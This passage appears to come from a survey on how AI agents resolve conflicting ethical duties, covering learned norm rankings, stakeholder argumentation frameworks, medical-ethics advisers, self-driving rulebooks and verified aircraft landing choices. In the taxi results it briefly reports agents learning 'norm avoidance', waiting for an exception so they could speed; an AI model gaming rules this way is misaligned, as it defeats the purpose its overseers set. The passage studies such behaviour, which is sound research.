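Planned tests will measure how much GRACE slows an agent down and reduces its performance, how reliably the agent follows its norms, and whether the system can learn from real human overseers. Until then, the main quantitative evidence for this approach comes from the bridge tests, which used a small simulated world and an automatic adviser. The bridge tests don't show whether a guard can recognise "reporting a risk" in a language model's output, which is probably the hardest part of the design.

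### Fixed rules or learned reasons

Jahn and colleagues criticise supervisors like the one for Pac-Man because designers must supply in advance a fixed set of rules that captures the full moral complexity of the setting. Designers can rarely do this, especially for general-purpose AI.

A defender of such supervisors can reply that people can edit the norm base at any time, as Neufeld and colleagues did when they added the danger zones. GRACE also improves only after somebody notices a mistake. Its therapy assistant ignored a patient's plan to self-harm because nobody had specified foreseeable harm as a reason to act. Any competent designer would have written that rule at the start.

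Dargasz proposes giving the agent some widely accepted rules before it starts learning. This is sensible, but it makes the two approaches look very similar, because both begin with a written set of rules that people amend as cases come up.

The two systems still differ in who can amend the rules. A nurse could tell the robot that it should have called the doctor because harm was likely, and the program would write the rule and its ranking. With the Pac-Man supervisor, an engineer would have to write both. A hospital may welcome letting nurses correct the robot, though it would presumably want someone to review each correction before it changed how the robot treats other patients.

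Learning from corrections also takes more preparation than one would expect from the criticism of fixed rules. In Dargasz's design, the adviser's reason must be one of the labels the agent already receives. If no label exists for "the patient is confused", an engineer has to add one, along with a way to detect confusion. A new duty to achieve something requires a policy that can carry it out. Dargasz trained the networks for rescuing and for avoiding collisions before the agent received any corrections, and acknowledges that this conflicts with the idea of adapting to new reasons.

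The bridge tests therefore show that an agent can learn two rules and a ranking that its designer had prepared it for, but not that it can handle a duty nobody foresaw. An engineer could have produced the same rules by adding three lines to a norm base.

### When the adviser is inconsistent

Dargasz writes that a correction guarantees agreement with the adviser in all future situations with the same morally relevant facts. This holds only if no later correction contradicts the earlier one.

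Suppose the adviser first tells the bridge agent to rank the duty to rescue above the ban on pushing. The agent obeys in the next conflict, and the adviser, perhaps after seeing the person on the bridge fall in, says that it shouldn't have pushed. The agent then adds the opposite ranking without removing the first, so each rule has priority over the other.

Under Horty's definitions, each rule then defeats the other whenever they conflict. The only proper scenario is the empty one, so the agent has no duty. The filter removes nothing, and the ordinary delivery policy determines the action. Two corrections made out of concern for both people would therefore leave neither protected. The algorithm in the thesis doesn't check for such a circle.

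A cycle in the ranking is also a fault in defeasible deontic logic, but there it can lead the Pac-Man supervisor to look for the least bad action. The bridge agent would instead continue its delivery.

Even a consistent adviser can cause this problem. Suppose a nurse tells the care robot that it should have called the doctor about a missed blood thinner. A week later, the robot calls about a missed sleeping pill, and the nurse says it should have respected the refusal. Both verdicts are sensible, but if the robot had the labels "refused" and "harmLikely" in both cases, it can't tell the cases apart and stores two opposite rankings.

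The nurse could avoid this by giving "serious harm" as the reason in the first case, provided the robot has such a label. Otherwise the robot cannot determine from the second correction whether the first ranking was wrong or sleeping pills are an exception. Thomason raises the same difficulty for Horty's theory in general. Evidence against a default can look just like an exception to it, and Thomason doubts that anyone has a good account of the difference.

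A single correction can also change more than the adviser intended. Suppose the robot stays silent at night because of both the duty of respect and a duty to keep quiet. The adviser says it should have reported the missed dose. The update ranks reporting above both duties, even though the adviser had no view about noise and a silent message to the doctor would have been fine.

The agent also learns nothing when the adviser doesn't respond. If it picks the right duty at random and the adviser doesn't object, it adds no ranking and picks at random again the next time. The same happens if it picks the wrong duty and the adviser isn't paying attention.

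Jahn and colleagues acknowledge that a reason theory can be only as good as the feedback behind it, and suggest studying the relationship formally. The bridge tests can't show how inconsistent feedback affects the theory because their adviser was a program that applied the same ranking throughout. A simple safeguard would be to check whether each correction would make the ranking circular before storing it. If so, the system could show the adviser the earlier case and ask what makes the new one different. The adviser might have changed their mind, in which case the old ranking should be removed, or might point to a fact for which the agent needs a new label.

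## Settling conflicts between stakeholders' rules

A machine's users, its manufacturer and the law may all supply norms for it. One nurse can give a care robot contradictory rankings, and several parties with different interests are even more likely to do so. When their norms conflict, the dispute is partly over whose rule should count.

*Building Jiminy Cricket* (Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre, 2018) describes a smart home that detects marijuana smoke in a teenager's room, in a place where possession is illegal. The house can alert the parents, alert both the parents and the police, or do nothing. Under the parents' norms, it should alert them but not the police. The legal norms require it to alert the police. The manufacturer's norms forbid reporting customers unless the law requires it.

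Liao and colleagues treat each stakeholder's norms as a source of arguments, and use formal argumentation to work out which arguments can be accepted together. They don't want to settle conflicts by majority vote or by always putting the same stakeholder first.

### Which arguments can stand together

The computer scientist Phan Minh Dung introduced *abstract argumentation* in 1995. It represents only which arguments attack which, not their content. An *argumentation framework* is a pair (Args, R), where Args is a set of arguments and R contains the pair (x, y) whenever x attacks y.

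Suppose there are four arguments about the care robot:

- *a:* The robot should call the doctor, because the patient has missed a blood thinner.
- *b:* It shouldn't call, because the patient refused.
- *c:* The refusal doesn't count, because the patient is confused.
- *d:* The doctor is already in the room and finds the patient lucid.

Here b attacks a, and c attacks b. The last argument, d, attacks both c and a, since there is no point in calling a doctor who is already there. Alcaraz solves a graph with the same attacks by hand:

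1. Nothing attacks d, so d stands.
2. Since d attacks a and c, both fall.
3. The only attack on b came from c, which has fallen, so b stands.

The result is {b, d}, and the robot doesn't call.

A set of arguments is *conflict-free* if none of its members attacks another. The set *defends* an argument if it attacks everything that attacks that argument. A conflict-free set that defends all its members is *admissible*, and an admissible set that contains everything it defends is *complete*. The smallest complete set is the *grounded extension*. A complete set that is not part of any larger complete set is a *preferred extension*. In the example, {b, d} is both the grounded extension and a preferred extension.

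Grounded and preferred extensions differ when arguments attack each other. If only a and b remain and each attacks the other, the grounded extension is empty, while {a} and {b} are both preferred extensions. The grounded extension thus handles mutual attack the way defeasible deontic logic handles two unranked rules. Preferred extensions are closer to Horty's proper scenarios, because each is a position the agent could consistently take.

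### The smart home's five arguments

Liao and colleagues build these arguments for the smart home:

| | Source | Argument |
|---|---|---|
| A | Parents | Don't alert the police, because the parents should deal with bad behaviour |
| B | Law | Alert the police, because the behaviour is illegal |
| C | Manufacturer | Don't alert the police, because that would harm a customer's privacy |
| D | Child | Medical use of marijuana doesn't count as illegal |
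| E | Sensors | This use is recreational |

A and B attack each other, and so do B and C. D attacks B, and E attacks D. Nothing attacks E, so D is defeated. The grounded extension is just {E}, which doesn't determine what the house should do. The preferred extensions are {B, E}, where the house calls the police, and {A, C, E}, where it doesn't.

Liao and colleagues choose between the cases for and against calling the police by attaching values to the norms and ranking those values. Legality comes first, followed by responsibility, privacy, autonomy, doing good to consumers, and health. The case for calling the police promotes legality and health, while the case against it promotes every value except legality.

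They offer two ways to compare such sets. Under the "democratic" principle, set A is at least as good as set B if, for each value in B, A contains a value ranked at least as high. Legality outranks every value in the opposing set, so the house calls the police. Under the "elitist" principle, A is at least as good as B if B contains a value that no value in A ranks below. Both sets contain health, the lowest value, so they tie.

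With a complete ranking like this one, the democratic principle amounts to comparing each side's highest value, and the elitist principle to comparing each side's lowest. The four extra values against calling the police don't change the result under either principle. The choice of labels can matter much more. If the manufacturer had added the label "legality" to its privacy argument, on the grounds that privacy is also a legal matter, the two sides would have tied under the democratic principle too.

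### Jiminy's four steps

Liao, Pardo and colleagues (2023), in *The Jiminy Advisor*, give up the single ranking, because the stakeholders may not agree on one. Their system, named after the cricket who acts as Pinocchio's conscience, stores a separate norm base for each stakeholder. It looks for contradictory duties in four steps and can stop as soon as it finds none:

1. It works out what each stakeholder's norms recommend on their own.
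2. It puts all the stakeholders' arguments into one graph.
3. It merges the norm bases, so that a single argument can use rules from several stakeholders.
4. It applies its own rules about whose view prevails in which circumstances.

In the smart home, the first step would show that the parties disagree, and the second would produce the two preferred extensions above. The third could remove the manufacturer's objection, because the manufacturer's norm makes an exception for reports that the law requires, and the legal norms require one. The parents' objection would remain, so Jiminy would need a rule of precedence, such as one that puts parents above the law for minor offences at home.

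The 2023 paper works through a different case, in which a smart speaker overhears a possible threat to many lives. The user's norms require it to protect privacy but also to report grave dangers. The manufacturer's norms require it to collect data without permission when it detects such a danger. The legal norms require it to comply with the law in general and, if the manufacturer does business in Norway, with the EU's data protection regulation.

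| Step | Duties |
|---|---|
| 1. Separate norms | Law: comply with the law. User: protect privacy. Manufacturer: collect data |
| 2. Combined arguments | Collect data and report, *or* protect privacy |
| 3. Merged norms | Comply with the law and the data regulation and report, *or* collect data and report, *or* protect privacy and comply with the data regulation |
| 4. Rules of precedence | Comply with the law and the data regulation, and report |

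The third step added a conflict by combining one of the manufacturer's norms with the legal norm. The manufacturer's norm counts being registered in Norway as doing business there. Together, the two norms created a duty to follow the data regulation, which neither party's norms could establish alone, and this duty conflicts with collecting data without permission. In a variant where the law instead permits the speaker not to protect privacy, the third step resolves every dilemma.

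In the fourth step, the law prevails over the manufacturer because the device collects data, and over the user because there is a threat. Without a threat, the user would prevail over the law. The duty to report comes from the user's own norms, but the user's privacy norm had been blocking it. The law's precedence removes that block.

An easily missed choice in the stakeholders' shared table of conflicting statements affects the second step, where the duty to comply with the law disappears from both options. The table counts collecting data without permission against complying with the law, but not the reverse, so the manufacturer's argument can attack the legal one without being open to attack in return. Whoever fills in the table can influence the outcome as much as whoever writes the rules of precedence.

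Liao and colleagues include a safeguard against stakeholders who try to give their own norms priority. Suppose the law prevails in emergencies, and the legal norms classify a conversation as an emergency while the user's norms defeat that classification. Jiminy settles that dispute first, without giving the law the precedence it would gain by winning.

The fourth step can still leave a dilemma unresolved. Jiminy might then leave all the actions open, as GRACE does in its therapy case, or pass on the duties from as many extensions as it can combine without contradiction. Liao and colleagues don't choose between these options. They prove several formal properties of the system, but their only evidence that it gives sensible advice is a set of worked examples.

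### Holding the argument during training

Alcaraz objects to running Jiminy inside a deployed agent. Jiminy needs a lot of computation before each action and can't learn from the action's consequences. Anyone with access to the device could also read or alter the stakeholders' norm bases. A manufacturer might have to reveal how its product works or what it has agreed with other companies, and its opponents could use this against it. Stakeholders therefore have a reason to disclose as little as possible.

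Alcaraz's alternative, π-NoCCHIO, holds the argument while the agent is training. Each stakeholder has an *avatar*, a formal model of its arguments, which its designers can write by hand or partly learn from data with ARIA. After each action, a judge considers every norm separately:

1. It translates the new situation into facts, and each avatar turns these into arguments about the norm.
2. It combines the arguments into one graph, in which the norm itself is one of the arguments.
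3. It computes the grounded extension. If mutual attacks leave the norm undecided, it consults a ranking of the stakeholders. An argument wins such a standoff if at least one of its supporters outranks every supporter of the other.
4. If the norm survives and the agent has not complied with it, the judge returns −1. Otherwise it returns 0.

In Alcaraz's example, an autonomous taxi has stopped on a city road, which a norm forbids. The taxi company's avatar attacks the norm with an exception for taxis. The law's avatar attacks the exception because a nearby car park has plenty of free spaces. This defeats the exception, so the norm applies and the taxi receives −1.

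If the ranking doesn't break a deadlock, the judge treats the norm as not in force, so the agent can take the disputed action without a penalty.

Like Neufeld's agents, the taxi learns separate estimates of its future violations and its reward. Designers can remove the avatars after training, which keeps their contents private, and reconnect them to investigate an accident. The system also lets a human operator switch a norm on or off, overriding all the stakeholders. Alcaraz acknowledges that an attacker could exploit this and suggests excluding the most sensitive norms.

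### A margin for small violations

The standard version of π-NoCCHIO always chooses from the actions with the fewest expected violations. Alcaraz considers this too strict for some uses and proposes *δ-lexicographic selection*. The agent keeps every action whose expected violations are within a margin δ of the lowest, then takes the one with the highest expected reward. In this example from the thesis, violations appear as positive numbers:

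| Action | Expected violations | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 10 |
| b | 1 | 20 |
| c | 0.2 | 15 |

Under the strict version, the agent picks a. With δ = 0.3 it also keeps c, and picks it for its higher reward. With δ = 1 it would pick b. The margin also stops the agent from rejecting a good action because of a tiny difference between two estimates it is still learning.

Alcaraz suggests the program could instead set the margin to, say, 10 percent of the gap between the best and worst actions. In the table, that is 0.1, so the agent picks a. But if a fourth action with 10 expected violations became available, the margin would rise to 1 and the agent would pick b, accepting a violation only because a far worse action had become possible. A fixed margin avoids this, though small concessions at many successive decisions could still add up.

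### The Taxi results

Alcaraz tested both versions on a 10-by-10 grid, where a taxi had to collect a passenger and drive to a building. The norms forbade driving on the pavement, speeding, and stopping on the road. The taxi company and the law each had an avatar. Each agent trained for 2 million steps, which took about 10 minutes.

In the first environment, Taxi-A, the agents learned to avoid violations and earned 77 of the 79 points possible on a fully compliant route. They lost the other two because they couldn't tell exactly when morning ended. Taxi-B removed the penalty for waiting before a pickup and added a reward for collecting the passenger. The agents earned the maximum of 140.5 points without a violation by waiting until evening, when an exception let them speed. Alcaraz studies this behavior, called norm avoidance, elsewhere in the thesis.

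In Taxi-C, an operator's override randomly reinstated the speed limit 10 percent of the time, and the agents learned to obey it. Taxi-D had a shortcut across a pavement tile. The strict agent didn't take it, but the other agent, which had a margin of 1, took it and earned a higher reward but committed one violation.

These tests show that a judge can turn arguments into a usable training signal. They provide little evidence about conflicts between stakeholders, because none of the attacks in the graphs was mutual. The taxi company's exceptions attacked the norms, the law's arguments attacked the exceptions, and nothing attacked the law's arguments, so the ranking of stakeholders was never used. Alcaraz also compared only the two versions of π-NoCCHIO with each other, so it isn't clear how much the avatars add to a single well-written norm base.

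### Who should set the rules of precedence

In 2018, Liao and colleagues expected certification authorities to rank the values when they approve a product, and suggested that users could set the ranking for non-critical systems. The 2023 paper takes Jiminy's rules as given and says only that their source depends on the field.

Letting users decide is attractive for a thermostat but causes problems in the smart home. If the parents rank autonomy first, the house will never report them or their children to the police, whatever it detects. The teenager is also a user and may want a different ranking. A certification authority would be more neutral between family members, but less so between the family and the state. Liao and colleagues also recognise the opposite danger, that a company could build a device that reports every offence, but they doubt anyone would want to buy it.

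Stakeholders have been compared to countries in international law, where no country ranks above another. But each country has its own rules for deciding which law applies in a cross-border case, while Jiminy uses one set for all stakeholders. The 2018 paper suggests that stakeholders might argue about the ranking itself in a second layer of argument. This could settle some disputes, but the second layer can also end without a resolution, and then someone outside the argument has to decide.

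It would be reasonable for a public authority to decide which rules take precedence where third parties could be seriously hurt, and for users to decide the rest within those limits. For the care robot, a patient could then choose whether relatives hear about a refused vitamin pill, but the manufacturer couldn't rank its own norms above a legal duty to report danger.

### When one stakeholder supplies many arguments

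As in defeasible deontic logic, the number of arguments on each side doesn't decide the outcome, so repeating a point gains a stakeholder nothing.

Submitting many different objections can defeat a norm, however, because a single unanswered objection is enough. Suppose a manufacturer worried about the cost of unnecessary calls submits 20 exceptions to the care robot's duty to tell the doctor. The hospital rebuts 19 and overlooks the last. Whenever that exception applies, the robot has no duty to call. The side with more time and lawyers therefore has an advantage, especially if it is trying to weaken a duty.

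The order of submission matters for the same reason. Liao and colleagues point out that if the manufacturer and the legal system submit their norms first, a user who has seen those norms can tailor their own in response, which may be unfair. Simultaneous submission would remove this advantage but leave some objections unanswered. Several rounds of replies would probably be fairer. Alcaraz suggests borrowing from formal dialogue games, in which the parties choose when to put forward an argument, so that they regain some control over what they reveal.

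A large number of arguments can also slow Jiminy down. Every independent pair of arguments that attack each other doubles the number of preferred extensions, so ten such pairs produce 1,024 of them. The grounded extension is much easier to compute. Alcaraz's program found it in an average of 6 milliseconds for a graph of 2,000 arguments and 13,000 attacks. For urgent decisions, Liao and colleagues propose using the recommendation from the last step Jiminy completed before time ran out.

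### Compromise or verdict

Liao and colleagues call Jiminy's results "moral agreements", though "agreement" fits some of them better than others. When an exception in the manufacturer's own norm defeats its objection to calling the police, the manufacturer has little reason to complain. Its norm already allowed reports that the law requires, and the merged norms only establish that this report is one of them.

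The parents, by contrast, do not agree to anything when a rule of precedence overrides them. Jiminy also does not search for compromises. The house can alert the parents without calling the police, which many people would see as a compromise, but only because the parents' norms include that option. If the parents had asked the house to do nothing and the law had required a call to the police, Jiminy would have had no step that could generate the option of alerting the parents.

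Whoever wrote the rules of precedence therefore decides any result reached at the fourth step. Designers also influence the earlier steps through the table of conflicts and the choice between grounded and preferred extensions. This is no reason to prefer an ordinary norm base, because its authors make the same decisions and may not record whose interests each rule serves. But when a call brings the police to a family's home, the family should be able to learn whether its own norms led to the call or someone ranked the law above them.

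## Duty conflicts in medicine, driving, aviation and war

Medicine, driving, aviation and war already had written rules, so engineers in these fields don't have to invent the duties, but they still need a way to resolve conflicts between them. Some learn a principle from ethicists' verdicts, others rank the rules, and one military design lets any prohibition block an action. The tests described here all used hand-written programs or conventional planning software rather than controllers that had learned how to act, so they are better evidence about the rules than about how well the rules would restrain a learned policy.

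### Four verdicts on refused treatment

Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, describe MedEthEx, a program that advises health workers on a problem much like the care robot's. When a competent adult has refused a treatment, the health worker must decide whether to try again to change the patient's mind or accept the refusal.

The team had earlier written a program that added up everyone's likely pleasure and displeasure. They abandoned that approach because it can justify violating one person's rights for the benefit of others. MedEthEx instead uses three duties in Ross's sense: to prevent harm, to do good, and to respect the patient's autonomy. A refusal of treatment is fully autonomous if the patient understands the situation, is under no outside pressure, and isn't acting from pain, medication or an irrational fear.

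An ethicist scores both actions on each duty, from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for the greatest satisfaction. Trying again always scores −1 on autonomy. Accepting scores +2 if the refusal is fully autonomous and +1 if it isn't. The program then works with the differences between the two actions. It learned from these four cases:

| Patient refuses | Harm | Benefit | Autonomy | Ethicists' verdict |
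|---|---|---|---|---|
| A life-saving antibiotic, because of long-held religious beliefs | 4 | 4 | −3 | Accept |
| A drug that would ease some symptoms of a virus, because of false rumours | 0 | 2 | −2 | Accept |
| Chemotherapy that would add a few months of life, because he is convinced he has no cancer | 2 | 2 | −2 | Try again |
| Simple surgery on a large facial growth, because he has resigned himself to being an outcast | 0 | 4 | −2 | Try again |

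A positive number means that trying again does better on that duty, and a negative number means that accepting does better.

### From verdicts to a principle

MedEthEx learns its principle by *inductive logic programming*, a kind of machine learning that produces logical rules instead of numerical weights. Each verdict gives the program a pair of actions in the right order, and reversing that pair gives it an example of the wrong order. The program starts with a rule under which every action is preferable to every other, then adds minimum differences until the rule accepts none of the reversed pairs. If this excludes a correct pair, the program adds another rule to cover it.

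A single condition covers the antibiotic case: an action is preferable if it does at least 3 points better on autonomy. The rule for the chemotherapy case requires an action to do at least 1 point better on harm and no more than 2 points worse on autonomy. Without the limit on autonomy, this rule would also make it preferable to keep pressing the patient who refused the antibiotic.

The program learned four such rules. Together they amount to the principle that a health worker should challenge a patient's refusal if it isn't fully autonomous and accepting it would cause some harm or deprive the patient of a large benefit.

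There are 18 possible cases, which combine three degrees of harm, three degrees of lost benefit, and two degrees of autonomy. The principle calls for accepting the refusal in 11 of them and challenging it in 7. The team found that it gave the right answer in the 14 cases not used for training. But the project's own ethicist and a book by Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock supplied both the training verdicts and the answers used to check the other cases, so this wasn't an independent test.

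Under the principle, the care robot's response depends on why the patient refuses. If a lucid patient understands the danger and still refuses the blood thinner, nobody should press them, even if they may die. If they refuse because of a false rumour, the robot should try again.

### Why weights failed

Anderson and colleagues rejected simple weights because they couldn't capture how the duties interact. The antibiotic and the chemotherapy are enough to show this. Let h, b and a be positive weights for harm, benefit and autonomy:

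- Accepting the refusal of the antibiotic requires 3a > 4h + 4b.
- Challenging the refusal of chemotherapy requires 2h + 2b > 2a, which means 4h + 4b > 4a.

Together these would make 3a greater than 4a, which is impossible for a positive weight.

However, this result depends on the scale. Accepting a fully autonomous refusal scores +2, only one point more than accepting one based on a rumour. If it scored +7 instead, weights of 1.1 for harm, 0.75 for benefit and 1 for autonomy would reproduce all 18 verdicts. The ethicists' verdicts therefore rule out weights on a scale that scores full autonomy only slightly above partial autonomy, but not weights in general.

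### From adviser to robot

MedEthEx leaves the decision to a person, but EthEl, an elder-care program by the same researchers, acts on the principle itself. A doctor enters the maximum harm a missed dose could do and how many hours the harm would take to reach that level, then does the same for the lost benefit. As time passes, the case for reminding the patient grows stronger, and so does the case for notifying the doctor if the patient ignores the reminders. EthEl acts once the principle favours it, so it would normally notify the doctor about a missed blood thinner much sooner than about a missed vitamin pill. UConn Today's *The Ethical Robot* describes a Nao robot that uses a principle of this kind to time its reminders and its messages to a doctor.

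EthEl treats notifying the doctor as equivalent to trying again in MedEthEx. This is questionable, because telling someone else about a refusal is arguably a greater intrusion than repeating a reminder. The scores in Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2017), in *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems*, do separate the two. Their elder care robot has six possible actions and seven duties. In this example, the other three duties score 0 for every action:

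| Action | Honour commitments | Stay ready for use | Do good | Respect autonomy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Remind | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Engage the patient | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −3 |
| Warn | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −3 |
| Notify | −1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −4 |
| Seek a task | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

The robot's principle selects "remind". Simply adding the scores would have left a three-way tie between reminding, charging and seeking a task.

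Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018), in *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot*, report building the design in simulation and on a real robot. The principle chooses every action, even when to recharge, and there is no separate learned policy to restrain, so the design isn't a normative supervisor in the usual sense. Only the principle involves learning, and the robot doesn't acquire it by trial and error.

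### GenEth and its ethicists

*GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) turned the method into a general tool. The program starts with no duties. An ethicist enters a case, says which action is better, and names the features that matter. The program infers from this whether to maximise or minimise each feature.

It also checks for contradictions. If two cases have identical scores but opposite verdicts, the ethicist must either name a new feature that distinguishes them or use a finer scale. With this check, the care robot would have asked the nurse how a missed blood thinner differs from a missed sleeping pill, instead of storing two opposite rankings.

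One of the examples is a car that can take control from its driver. Six cases produced a principle under which taking control is preferable to leaving the driver alone, or the reverse, if it meets any one of these conditions:

- It does better at staying in lane.
- It does better at preventing a collision.
- It does better at preventing imminent harm to people.
- It does better at keeping to the speed limit, and no more than 1 point worse at preventing harm.
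- It does no more than 1 point worse on staying in lane, respecting the driver's autonomy, keeping to the speed limit and preventing harm.

If a driver swerves out of the lane to avoid a child, the principle prefers both taking control, which would do better at staying in lane, and leaving the driver alone, which would do better at preventing harm. None of the six cases involve a conflict between staying in lane and a person's safety, and GenEth guarantees consistency only for the cases it was given. Anderson and Anderson acknowledge that the principle is incomplete and expect further cases to refine it, but someone would have to think of a case like this one before it could be added.

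In a test of GenEth, five ethicists each answered 28 questions about medication reminders, refused treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. The ethicists agreed with the program in 123 of 140 answers, or 88 percent, and a majority agreed with it on every question.

That figure is somewhat inflated. One of the five ethicists was the project's own, who agreed every time. The other four agreed in 95 of 112 answers, or 85 percent. Also, 60 percent of the questions were cases the program had learned from. On those, the test mainly measures whether outside ethicists share the verdicts the program was given.

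The ethicists disagreed most about refused treatment, which is the problem the care robot faces. Anderson and Anderson think machines shouldn't make decisions on which ethicists genuinely disagree. This restriction is sensible for an adviser, which can leave the decision to its user, but a robot alone with a patient at night still has to do something.

### A robot between patient and caregiver

Parkinson's disease can stiffen facial muscles, so patients may look blank when they are upset, and caregivers may misread them. In *An Intervening Ethical Governor for a Robot Mediator in Patient-Caregiver Relationships*, Shim and Arkin designed a robot that supervises people instead of a learned policy. It sits in on therapy sessions and intervenes when someone's dignity is at risk.

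The governor has six hand-written rules, taken from clinical manuals. The patient must not yell, use foul language, interrupt, or stay silent for too long. The patient must stay until the end of the session, and everyone must be safe. Sensors turn what happens in the session into true-or-false facts. For example, the patient counts as "yelling" when their voice stays a set amount above its average level for longer than a set time. That average is measured in the first few minutes.

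If several rules fire at the same time, the governor follows an expert's ranking, with safety first. It chooses at random between rules of equal rank, whereas GRACE's therapy assistant would leave the choice to the learned agent. The robot speaks only in response to the highest-ranked rule but can add gestures for the others. If the patient swears during a dangerous exercise, the robot says they should stop because it isn't safe, and it might also make a calming gesture. It doesn't repeat an intervention that has already failed.

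An occupational therapy expert reviewed the rules and asked for changes so that the robot wouldn't blame patients. Rewording doesn't fully solve the problem, because every rule except the safety rule concerns the patient's behaviour. A caregiver who shouts at a patient therefore breaks none of them. Another component, described in Shim, Arkin and Pettinati's *Intervening Ethical Governor* (2017), partly fills this gap. It looks for moments when the patient feels shame and the caregiver shows too little empathy, and responds with gestures.

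The rule about staying also conflicts with the patient's right to refuse treatment. The robot asks a patient who has walked out to come back, and it has no rule for checking whether the decision to leave was autonomous.

The team ran the governor on a humanoid robot in staged situations, then showed videos to people aged 60 or over and interviewed them. The team used the answers to look for improvements but gave no figures for how often viewers thought the robot had acted appropriately.

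### Rulebooks for self-driving cars

A self-driving car has many more rules to follow than a therapy robot, including those of traffic law, safety, comfort and local custom. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) present a method they used on nuTonomy's self-driving cars. A *rulebook* is a set of rules with an order of priority that can leave some pairs unranked. Each rule measures how badly a possible outcome violates it, for example by how many metres the car crosses the centre line.

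One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it does worse, there is a higher-ranked rule on which it does better. Suppose a car is behind a slow cyclist on a narrow road. Its rulebook ranks both "stay in lane" and "leave the cyclist enough room" above "don't waste time", but doesn't rank the first two against each other:

| Option | Distance over the line | Shortfall in room for the cyclist | Delay |
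|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the cyclist | 0 m | 0 m | 17 s |
| Overtake across the line | 2 m | 0 m | 0 s |
| Squeeze past in lane | 0 m | 0.5 m | 0 s |

Following the cyclist is better than either way of overtaking, because the only rule on which it does worse ranks below whichever rule the overtaking would break. If the car couldn't follow, the rulebook wouldn't settle which way to overtake. Designers could then rank the rule on leaving the cyclist room above the lane rule, and the car would cross the line. This wouldn't overturn any earlier comparison. Censi and colleagues work out which changes preserve earlier comparisons, which is useful when a company adapts one rulebook to several countries.

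The example also shows the usual drawback of a strict order. The car would follow the cyclist whether the delay was 17 seconds or half an hour.

Later work turned such rankings into driving plans. *Rule-Based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues, 2021) first requires the car to satisfy all the rules. If no plan can, it relaxes rules, starting with the lowest priority, until one can. *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles* (Veer, Leung and colleagues, 2022) converts the ranking into a reward that preserves the order, so that standard optimisation software can find a good route. The method produced about seven to ten plans per second in simulated traffic. Both methods calculate the car's path from a model of its motion rather than filtering the output of a learned driving policy.

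### Traffic law and the cyclist

Traffic law already contains many exceptions, which suits defeasible deontic logic. In Queensland, for example, drivers may cross the centre line to pass a cyclist if they can see the road ahead clearly and it is safe. In the logic, with P for an explicit permission, this could be:

t1: ⇒ O(¬crossLine)

t2: passingCyclist, clearView, safe ⇒ P(crossLine)

t2 > t1

In *Traffic Rules Compliance Checking of Automated Vehicle Maneuvers* (2023), Bhuiyan, Governatori and colleagues encoded Queensland's traffic rules in this logic and ran 40 experiments on eight traffic scenarios. Their program checks whether a manoeuvre complies but doesn't steer the car. As with "likely harm", someone has to turn vague terms like "safe" into definite labels.

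Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision*, take a different approach to the same situation. Instead of an exception in the law, their car monitors how well its behaviour suits three stakeholders. Each has a score between 0 and 1:

- The *policymaker's* score falls as the car moves over the centre line.
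- The *cyclist's* score falls if the car comes within 8 metres, and falls further if it stays that close for more than 5 seconds.
- The *driver's* score falls after the car has spent 10 seconds within 12 metres of the cyclist.

If any score drops below 0.7, the supervisor signals the planner to search for a new path. The planner can then lower the penalty for entering areas that traffic rules forbid.

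In the simulation, the car without a supervisor stayed in its lane behind the cyclist and reached its goal in 35 seconds. By then, the driver's score had fallen to zero. With the supervisor, the driver's score dropped below the threshold after 11.5 seconds, and the car then crossed the line, overtook the cyclist, returned to its lane, and arrived in 18 seconds. The policymaker's and the cyclist's scores fell during the manoeuvre, but all three scores were back at 1 afterwards.

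Both cars used a standard path-search algorithm and a hand-built controller. The supervisor should work with other planners, including learned ones, but Suryana and colleagues tested it only in this scenario.

They also say that the trigger only detects that a stakeholder is dissatisfied. It does not resolve conflicts between values, and the planner has to find a better path. In the test, the lane rule was overridden because a driver had become impatient. The cut-off is 0.7 for every stakeholder, but the scoring formulas favour some over others. With the published settings, the car can go about 1.8 metres over the line before the policymaker's score drops below 0.7. The cyclist's score drops below 0.7 when the car is within about 6.2 metres, so on a narrow road nearly any overtaking would trigger another search for a path.

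Queensland's exception and the supervisor could produce the same manoeuvre, but for different reasons. The exception requires a clear view of the road and disregards the driver's impatience. The supervisor's scores count impatience but don't cover visibility or oncoming traffic, and Suryana and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold misses this part of a human driver's judgement. It seems best to combine the two, with the law determining when the car may cross the line and the scores helping it decide whether to do so.

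### An aircraft with nowhere good to land

Unlike a car, which can usually stop while it looks for a better plan, an aircraft running out of fuel has to come down somewhere, and every place within reach may be bad. Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher, Marija Slavkovik and Matt Webster studied such choices for pilotless aircraft in *Formal Verification of Ethical Choices in Autonomous Systems* (2016).

The aircraft makes decisions with a hand-written program called a rational agent, which selects plans according to its beliefs and goals. The designers add an ethical policy, a list of principles ordered by how bad it is to break them. They also state which principles a plan would break in which circumstances. The agent uses a plan that breaks no principle if there is one. Otherwise, it looks for the plan whose breaches are least serious according to the policy.

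Suppose the policy ranks "don't harm people" above "don't harm animals", and both above "don't damage property". The aircraft can reach a playing field with people on it, a pasture with cows, or an empty road where it would hit a road sign. It lands on the road. If the road has traffic, it lands in the pasture.

Dennis and colleagues checked the agent with a *model checker*, a program that explores every way another program could run under given assumptions. They proved that the agent always chooses the plan it believes is the most ethical one available. This proof is stronger than a long series of successful tests, which can easily miss a rare failure, as the early Pac-Man tests probably did.

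The proof covers the agent's choices only "to the best of its beliefs". If the camera misses a motorcyclist on the road, the agent believes the road is empty and lands there, which is consistent with the proof. The proof also takes the ranking as given. If designers count even a remote chance of hitting someone as a breach, the aircraft will fly into a herd of cows to avoid that risk.

The method works because the agent's program is short and consists of explicit plans, so it could not be used to check a large neural network. But designers could let a learned component propose landing sites and have the verified agent make the final choice. The proof would still cover that choice, but not whether the learned component had missed a better site or described one wrongly.

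### Permission to fire

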